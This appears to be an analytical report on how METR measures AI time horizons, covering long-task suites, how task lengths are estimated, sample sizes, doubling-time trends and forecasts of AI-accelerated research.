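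where p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₀ = 0.3975 and p₁ = 0.5, METR would need about 180 tasks.

The tasks would have to be unrelated projects, and TH1.1 has only around 80 task families across all lengths. One successful baseline per task would take over 4,300 expert hours, about 1.7 times the total for the 2025 paper, and cost nearly $220,000 at $50 an hour. If half of the attempts failed after taking as long as the successful ones, the cost would double.

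The agent runs could cost even more. Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on MirrorCode cost $251. At that price, six runs on each of 180 tasks would cost about $270,000. METR would have to pay that again for every new model, whereas it pays for the baselines once.

The figure of 180 is also for a case where METR already knows the old model's success rate. If it had to measure both models and their results were unrelated, it would need about 370 tasks. But models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in Kwa and colleagues' data. Part of that correlation arises because all models do worse on longer tasks, so it is probably lower among tasks of equal length. With a correlation of 0.5, METR would again need about 180 tasks.

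Larger differences are much easier to detect. METR could tell a 12-hour horizon from a 48-hour one with about 45 tasks.

### How shorter tasks and a shared slope reduce the number

If METR knows the slope, it can also distinguish the two models with tasks shorter than 24 hours, using far less expert time.

| Task length | Success with a 12-hour horizon | Success with a 24-hour horizon | Tasks needed | Expert hours for one baseline each |
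|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 75% | 82% | about 280 | about 560 |
| 8 hours | 56% | 66% | about 195 | about 1,550 |
| 24 hours | 40% | 50% | about 180 | about 4,400 |
| 72 hours | 25% | 34% | about 210 | about 15,100 |

Two-hour tasks need only an eighth of the expert time, but results on them alone can't distinguish a longer horizon from a steeper slope. A model that passes 82% of two-hour tasks has a 24-hour horizon if its slope is 0.6, but only a 12-hour horizon if its slope is 0.84. The steeper slope is roughly what METR's data give when all models share one slope. To measure how fast success falls with task length, METR needs tasks of several lengths, including some near the horizon.

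If all models share a slope, METR can estimate it from every model's results instead of relying on one model's few long-task failures. A slope of 0.84 would also make success rates differ more between models. METR would then need about 90 tasks of 24 hours each (about 2,200 expert hours) instead of 180. This lower number is enough only if the strongest models have the same slope as the rest.

Shorter tasks also can't show whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the lengths already tested. METR would need some long tasks to check that, but far fewer than 180. With 24 unrelated 24-hour tasks, it could measure a success rate near 50% to within about 20 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one, but precise enough to reveal a large error in the curve, such as a model passing 15% of the tasks when the curve predicts 50%. One baseline per task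 would take 576 hours, about a quarter of the total baseline time for the 2025 paper.

### Long tasks built by others

Several other groups have built suites of long tasks, though their lengths are all estimates.

| Suite | Tasks | Kind of work | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | software projects | 40–400 hours |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 | genomics and biomedicine | 10–40 hours |
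| DAYJOB | 130 | healthcare and finance | 13.6 and 16.6 hours on average |
| MirrorCode | 25 | rebuilding existing programs | 2–17 weeks for one program |

These suites contain about 300 tasks, though some may not be long by METR's definition. Timed long tasks are therefore much scarcer than long tasks in general.

METR can't simply add these tasks to its own suite, because time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR said in its January note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software work. The rules for passing also differ. In DAYJOB, an AI judge checks the agent's files against a list of yes-or-no criteria, typically around 50, and the agent has to meet all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of healthcare attempts. If every healthcare task took the average 13.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, the model's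 50% horizon would be about 2 hours. This is consistent with METR's much longer horizons for software work, because DAYJOB measures different work by a stricter standard.

### Estimating lengths instead of timing people

The cheapest substitute for a baseline is an estimate. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks that AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, explains that HCAST uses the task creator's estimate if no baseline succeeded. The creator knows the intended solution and may underestimate how long a newcomer would take to find it.

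Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors in the estimates but not a bias they share. METR could estimate the length of every task and use a few baselines to check for such a bias. If individual estimates and baselines vary as much as METR found, successful baselines on 20 randomly chosen tasks would show the average bias to within a factor of about 1.8. For 24-hour tasks, this would take 480 hours and cost $24,000, about a ninth of the cost of timing all 180. The check works only if people can complete the chosen tasks, because dropping those that everyone failed would limit it to the easier ones.

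### Using records of past work

Existing records can show how long people took without anyone repeating the work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, took working times from the edit histories of Google documents. The tasks averaged about 3 hours. The people who made these documents were writing reference answers rather than taking a timed test, and an edit history misses time spent thinking or reading.

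METR tried a similar approach with a much larger project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each of the 82 documented improvements. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for every 1% increase in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

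Most of those hours went into ideas that did not work, according to the interviews. Public records of a project usually show only the successes, so an estimate based on the finished changes would be far too short. The contributors also knew the project well, while METR's task lengths refer to the time a newcomer would need.

METR used the speedrun to compare costs instead of estimating a time horizon. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Comparing costs avoids having to decide when a long project is finished, but the results can't be placed on METR's time horizon chart.

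### Rebuilding existing software

MirrorCode saves work on instructions and scoring by having an agent rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, so the original defines what to build and supplies the correct answers for the tests. Some tests are hidden so that the agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs, and it has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code.

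Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7's version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, so rebuilding software does not solve the problem of timing people. Gotree, as a "mirror" task, may also be easier to divide than METR's definition of a long task allows, because several programmers could each take some of the commands once the shared parts were in place.

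Since the programs are open source, models may have seen the original code in training, so Epoch AI checked how well models remembered it. Agents rebuilt some programs that models didn't seem to remember and failed to rebuild others that models did seem to remember. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a METR post from April, presented the early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. That is fair for this kind of task, but engineers on ordinary projects rarely have a working copy of the finished product to compare with. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 already scored 56%, the highest of any model, but that every model still failed the most complex tasks. MirrorCode can therefore still distinguish between strong models.

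### Giving credit for milestones

Scoring only the final result discards much of the information from a long run, because an agent that stops a few steps from the end gets the same zero as one that made no progress.

The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, gives credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a chain of 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one machine to another until it can copy data from a protected database. It gets five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

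Nine milestones still give much less information than nine separate tasks, because an agent that gets stuck at the third never tries the fourth. They also can't be used directly in METR's curve, which requires a pass or fail on each task of known length. METR could treat reaching each milestone as a separate task and estimate how long a human would take to get there. One network would then provide tasks of several lengths, but they would all belong to the same task family.

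*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 tasks in areas such as chip design and climate science, reports both the average partial credit and the share of tasks on which a model earned at least 95% of the available credit. These two kinds of score can differ widely. In DAYJOB, an agent that met each of 48 independent criteria 97% of the time would average 97% in partial credit but pass only 23% of the tasks. A client who needs every part to be right would reject most of its work.

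### Grading by people

People can judge solutions that no program could score. In METR's test on its own code, maintainers graded each fix as they would a colleague's. A score of 0 meant the fix needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 that it needed minor changes before METR could use it, 0.75 that it was usable apart from trivial flaws, and 1 that it was ready as is. The test covered only five issues, one of which METR split in two.

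METR reports on its page of time horizon estimates that, in later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Automatic scores therefore probably overstate how much of an agent's work people could use.

Human grading costs money for every run. With 180 tasks and six runs of each, one-hour reviews would take 1,080 hours per model. Reviewing four models would take about as many hours as running one baseline for every task. A large project would probably take more than an hour to review, and reviewers may disagree. DAYJOB reduces this cost by having experts write the criteria once and an AI judge apply them to every attempt, but the scores then depend on the judge's accuracy.

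### METR's plans before November 2026

METR had expected to run short of long tasks. In September 2025, Rein predicted that if horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 16 hours by autumn 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached that length in May 2026. Rein mentioned two ways to keep up: adapting work that people had already done, or writing new tasks and having AI models or people grade the results.

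METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for September to November, says METR was building longer tasks and improving existing ones. TH1.1 followed in January 2026, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for December to February, already called it "nearly saturated" and said METR would have to design still longer tasks. One result of this work was MirrorCode, whose launch Epoch AI announced in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR then published results from its own suite of longer tasks, TH2, in Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

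## What has METR's second suite, with longer tasks, found?

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. On tasks that a program can check, AI models are still improving exponentially. They do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

These findings come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary does not give the number of tasks in TH2, how many of them people completed while being timed, a time horizon for any model, or a new limit to replace METR's 16-hour warning. It covers the kinds of work that are hard for models in more detail than the length of the tasks they can complete.

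### What tasks beyond 30 hours can settle

TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and its fitted curves give an odd result beyond that length. The table extends the curves to 100 hours. The row for Claude Mythos Preview assumes a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours.

| Fitted curve | 8 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (slope 0.84) | 64% | 50% | 32% | 18% |
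| Claude Opus 4.6, own slope (0.6) | 56% | 46% | 33% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared slope (0.84) | 51% | 37% | 21% | 11% |

The first two curves cross at about 33 hours. For longer tasks, they predict that Opus 4.6 will do better than Mythos, which is hard to believe because Opus 4.6 is older and has a shorter horizon. More likely, the curve for Opus 4.6 is too flat, as METR's tests of other curves had already suggested. With the shared slope, Mythos stays ahead at every task length.

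Running both models on 40-hour tasks would test this directly, but distinguishing a 33% success rate from a 21% one takes about 120 unrelated tasks, by the same formula that gave 180 tasks for distinguishing a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one. A few dozen new tasks probably wouldn't be enough to determine which of the two curves for Opus 4.6 is better.

### Joining a new suite to an old one

Results from a new suite also have to be comparable with the old ones. TH1 and TH1.1 had 155 tasks in common, so METR's move from one to the other was a fairly small change. Even so, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed large changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2,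 GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones.

Adding much longer tasks makes this harder. For example, the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts that the model will pass about 10% of 40-hour tasks. If it fails all 30 new tasks of that length, the fit has to become steeper, and the 50% horizon may move as well, even though METR has learned nothing new about how the model does on one-hour tasks. If METR doesn't rerun the older models, their horizons will be based on a different mix of tasks from those of the newest models.

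### Has the ceiling moved, or has the doubt shifted to the lengths?

METR can raise its suite's ceiling without timing people on the new tasks, provided models fail enough of them. But the ceiling in hours, and any horizon near it, can be no more accurate than the lengths assigned to those tasks.

Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on "difficulty estimation and baselining", which suggests METR still relies on both estimates and timed attempts.

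The two kinds of uncertainty shrink at different rates as a suite grows. Suppose a model passes about half of n unrelated tasks whose lengths are all near its horizon, and the slope is known to be β. The limited number of passes and failures then gives the logarithm of the horizon a standard deviation of roughly 2/(β√n). If the task lengths are estimates with the random error METR found, these errors add 1.05/√n. With β at 0.84, the two sources give the following 95% ranges, as a factor in each direction.

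| Tasks near the horizon | Range from passes and failures | Range from random errors in lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 8 | factor of 2.5 |
| 25 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| 100 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.2 |

The calculation ignores that noisy lengths flatten the curve, and it is only approximate when there are as few as five tasks. Even so, random errors in the lengths never become the main problem, because adding tasks reduces their effect along with that of the other errors.

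Adding tasks does not shrink an error that all the length estimates share. Suppose such an error doubles every task length, and so doubles the horizon. With five tasks, the error would be small compared with the uncertainty from passes and failures. With 25 it would be nearly as large as that uncertainty, and with 100 it would be larger. METR could therefore publish a much narrower interval from a larger suite and have good reason to trust the ranking of models, while the horizons in hours remained doubtful.

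Adding longer tasks reduces one error in TH1.1, the inflated length estimates for its longest tasks. Once a suite has plenty of 60-hour and 100-hour tasks, some of them will get estimates of 24 hours by mistake, which will partly offset the shorter tasks that are overestimated at 24 hours. The inflation will then mainly affect the longest tasks in the new suite, which are well above the horizon of a model with a 16-hour horizon but may not be above the horizons of its successors.

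So both have probably happened. The added tasks let METR compare models on a wider range of work, but estimated task lengths can't make the horizons accurate in hours. The case for a higher ceiling would be strongest if the newest models failed many of the added tasks for reasons other than cheating or a small budget, and if METR had timed people on a random sample of those tasks.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian had urged using their diagnostic plots, especially when benchmarks add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' update has an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

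### An index that doesn't need hours

Another appendix describes the modelling method for a measure called MCI, which Newsroom America does not mention. The name suggests a capability index similar to Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model.

Such an index would avoid part of the problem with long tasks, because it can estimate a task's difficulty from which models pass it, without data on how long a person would take. METR could include a 200-hour project that nobody has timed. But the index would still need tasks that the best model fails, just as a time horizon estimate does.

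An index score isn't measured in hours, so a score of 160 means little to someone deciding whether to give a model a week's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting scores back into hours, in which the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. The rule is based on models that METR has already measured. Applying it to stronger models assumes that it still holds at lengths where METR had few or no tasks, so the resulting hours are a forecast and can't be used to check TH2.

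An index may rank models nearly as well as time horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's existing horizons follow a general ability score almost perfectly, so expressing ability in hours probably never added much to the ranking.

### Tests of judgement

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding attempts that succeed. This works well when a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a researcher who chooses a new direction might only find out a year later whether it was a good one. A model could therefore become very good at week-long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding which programs to write.

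This matters for METR's wider question of how far AI could speed up AI research. Earlier in November, METR had published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The update included two tests of judgement relevant to that question.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

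These two statements are hard to reconcile if the bar is usefulness to METR, but they are consistent if the bar is lower. For example, it might only require a design that makes sense and could run, even if METR wouldn't choose to use it. The article doesn't define the bar. Either way, the models have improved over the year but have not yet produced an evaluation that METR wants.

The zero is stronger evidence the more designs METR scored. If METR scored ten unrelated designs, a model that produced a useful one 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing none. With fifty designs, a model that produced a useful one 6% of the time would have about the same chance. A model that scored zero on a small test could therefore still be a useful source of ideas, if someone had time to sort through the bad ones.

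In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). The five tasks in that evaluation included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments with ratings, and a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a restricted budget. METR had ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

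Scoring a short argument is a useful test because it requires judgement but takes a person only minutes. If human time were a good guide to difficulty for all kinds of work, a model with a horizon of many hours should find it easy. The result is another reason not to apply a horizon from software tasks to research as a whole.

Either test would be difficult to turn into a time horizon. METR would need many such tasks with known human times and a clear pass mark, and the pass mark would depend on the scorer's taste. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar also has no natural doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

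Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### How the results compare with work inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, uses the company's own records to estimate how often coding agents completed real research tasks there without help. These estimates help check whether success in METR's suites carries over to ordinary research.

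| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical lengths for the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures imply a slope of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours under METR's formula. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos on the older suite. The models and tasks differ, but Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

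People disagree about what this gap means. Part of it may come from timing different people. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, a 2.2-hour horizon there would correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which could account for the whole gap.

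The other explanation is that real research contains more work that models are bad at, whatever its length. OpenAI's figures give this some support. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain some of the difference, but with a slope of 0.66, length could explain the whole drop from 79% to 25% only if the coding tasks were about 40 times as long.

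Naam favours the second explanation. He credits METR's new report with trying to close the gap, but still thinks benchmark horizons far exceed what models can do in practice. Timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would help decide between the two explanations. If the newcomers took ten times as long as OpenAI estimated, the benchmark and the company's records would largely agree. If they took about as long as estimated, the tasks in METR's original suite would be much easier for AI models than real work of the same length.

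## What does the shortage of long tasks do to growth trends and forecasts?

Forecasters are usually less interested in one model's time horizon than in how fast horizons grow. They plot the best models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it. The line is

log₂ h = a + d/D

where h is the horizon of a model released on date d, a sets the height of the line and D is the doubling time. The shortage of long tasks makes the newest horizons uncertain, but an error changes D only if it affects old and new models differently.

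### Errors in level and errors in slope

In an invented series of five models released six months apart, the true horizons are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. If every task length in the suite is twice what it should be, the measured horizons are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. They still double every six months, because multiplying every horizon by the same number raises them all without changing the ratios between them.

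If only the newest model's horizon is wrong, the measured values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 hours, and the line gets steeper. The last column of the table shows when a line fitted to the last three models reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Error | Doubling time, all five models | Doubling time, last three models | Wait from the newest model to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 20 months |
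| All horizons doubled | 6 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Only the newest horizon doubled | 5 months | 4 months | 10 months |

If every model's time horizon estimate doubles, the forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time. If only the newest model's estimate doubles, the time left until the forecast date halves, because the trend line ends higher and is steeper. Doubling the newest estimate shortens the doubling time more when the trend covers fewer models.

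The shortage of long tasks mostly causes errors in the horizon estimates for the newest models. METR's corrections for noisy task lengths and for its fitting mistake both lowered the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones.

A ceiling on horizon estimates can also make growth look slower than it was. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". If its true horizon is 30 hours, plotting it at 16 puts the point 14 hours too low.

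### How the measured doubling time has changed

| Suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Moving to TH1.1 shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although that comparison uses the old TH1 estimates for models from before 2023.

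METR attributes the steeper recent trend to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was therefore 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1, or 5.7 and 6.5 doublings. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which can do only a few minutes of work. GPT-5's higher estimate also steepened the trend.

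The new figure of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the two suites share most of their tasks and their estimates should differ by less than the interval allows.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months (110 days) across TH1.1 and TH2. This is slower than the 89-day estimate from TH1.1 for the period since 2024, but the two estimates use different models as well as different tasks, so the gap doesn't establish that growth slowed.

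### Was the acceleration of 2025 real?

Tom Cunningham was concerned that consistent errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a TH1.1 horizon of 1 hour, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which implies one doubling every 3.7 months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, the same as the long-run trend, and the acceleration would disappear. If it were twice as long, the doubling time would be 2.6 months.

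An error that large seems unlikely for Opus 4.5. Its horizon also depends on tasks under 8 hours, most of which METR has timed, so the long tasks' lengths would have to be wrong by more than a factor of two to produce it. A smaller error could still explain part of the acceleration.

In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, argues that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a 7-month doubling time would become 7.6 months. Kwa adds that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

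This defends the trend since 2019 well, but the trend since 2024 less well. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on TH1.1, six doublings below Opus 4.5. Removing one of those doublings would lengthen the doubling time by 20%. Kwa himself writes that he has "increasing worries as the benchmark nears saturation". In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation the public data allowed.

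Some of the evidence for faster growth doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post written after the release of TH1.1, notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses no task lengths, also became about twice as fast in early 2024. This supports a real acceleration, but one that began before 2025. The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports it on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

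Readers of the forum post noticed another reason to doubt the newest 50% horizons. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, but its 50% horizon had jumped. One reader suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, and another replied that some METR staff thought so too. METR later found that noise in the task lengths does inflate them. But the slower growth at 80% did not continue in the next measurement, where the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was more than two and a half times that of Opus 4.6.

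### Extending the trend to a month of work

Kwa thinks the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend reaches 167 working hours matter more than any model's exact horizon. The original paper's trend reached that length in 2030. Getting there from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 takes five doublings.

| Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon | Date if Opus 4.5's true horizon was half as long |
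|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | February 2029 |

Halving the starting horizon delays the date by three to seven months. Choosing a different doubling time moves it by up to 17 months, and the effect is larger for more distant targets. The forum post used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is between the trends for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone. It projected that models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months if that pace continued.

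Its author thought the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and didn't expect the pace to continue because that expansion would have to slow once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of their computing power. A straight-line forecast can't account for such a slowdown, because it depends on whatever drove past growth continuing at the same rate.

Extending the trend line also assumes that month-long tasks differ from the suite's shorter ones only in length. Kwa doubts that anyone has defined such tasks well enough for the extrapolation to have one answer. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's suite has no tasks that involve repeated contact with a person, so neither reading follows from the data.

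Time horizons might also grow faster than exponentially. Kwa sees a good argument for this, which is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling would never get there. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes such a speed-up in its model. According to Kwa, changing one parameter that controls the speed-up can move the forecast date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

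The existing data can hardly determine how quickly doubling times are shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 40 months. But the first five would take 16.4 months, compared with 20 if the doubling time stayed constant, a difference of less than one doubling. Measuring the newest model at twice its true horizon could make growth appear to accelerate just as much, so forecasts that assume shrinking doubling times depend heavily on the least certain horizons.

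*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, makes a forecast without extrapolating a trend. It counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The post also cites AI agents that built a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. It concludes that after ten more months of rapid progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half of 24-hour tasks. However, solving a task once in several attempts is a much lower standard than a 50% horizon, and a browser is a well-specified product that people may have chosen because it suits AI agents.

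### Measuring growth with an index

A benchmark index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can track progress without timed tasks, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR used AECI in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of reports that AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

The Indian Express reported that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

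Errors in human task lengths can't affect this result, but it still depends heavily on the newest models. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Even that jump may be modest, because Marcus pointed out in May that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's index.

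This may also explain why METR's other November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign that the pace recently doubled. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models from several companies, whereas the Anthropic study covered one company and included models that outsiders can't test.

The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two growth rates, so it depends on the earlier period as much as the recent one. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times. METR also noted that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research.

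An index also assumes that equal steps on its scale represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI meets this condition. Lewis explains that higher scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, and a claim about acceleration requires knowing how much. Time horizons have the same problem, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are much easier than others. AECI's growth is therefore evidence that scores are rising faster, but showing that abilities are improving twice as fast requires a further argument.

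Forecasters have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress and infers how much AI must be helping researchers. Training compute isn't growing faster, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for the doubling. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in her simple model their labour must become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to roughly tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. If such gains speed up further gains, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

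Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report. She points out that her tenfold estimate agrees with Anthropic employees' estimates of about twelvefold, but this adds little support because METR considered the informal polls of employees very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether the acceleration is likely to last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

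### Converting index scores into hours

The rule of thumb for converting index scores back into hours, one doubling of the 80% horizon for about every five points on Epoch AI's index, amounts to

new 80% horizon = old 80% horizon × 2^(points gained/5)

At five points per doubling, a model 15 points above one with a 3-hour horizon would have a horizon of 24 hours. If a doubling took four points, it would be 40 hours, and if it took six, 17 hours. The conversion assumes that the rule still holds for stronger models and that they gain points in the same mix of skills as earlier ones. A model could instead gain five points from subjects that METR's suite doesn't cover.

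Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI, Anthropic's index, to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate also assumes that this index can stand in for Epoch AI's. The low end of his range is the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1, so that suite can't confirm it.

### Do company records contradict the converted horizons?

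In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares converted horizons with AI companies' own records. He reports 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The converted horizons were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice.

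OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's figure for the company. Fitting METR's formula to the October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam got the same number after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula has to be extrapolated far below two hours. Google's figure comes from its release of Gemini 4 Argon and covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

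The ratio of 33 compares a forecast with a record, not two measurements. Mythos's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The conversion to newer models adds almost another factor of three. If that conversion is wrong, the gap is much smaller than Naam says.

The two kinds of horizon also use different tasks and may be based on different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and maintainers in METR's small test could explain a 12-fold gap, but not a 33- or 41-fold one. Naam puts the effect of familiarity with the code at up to tenfold. He also acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had warned that benchmark and real-world lengths might differ.

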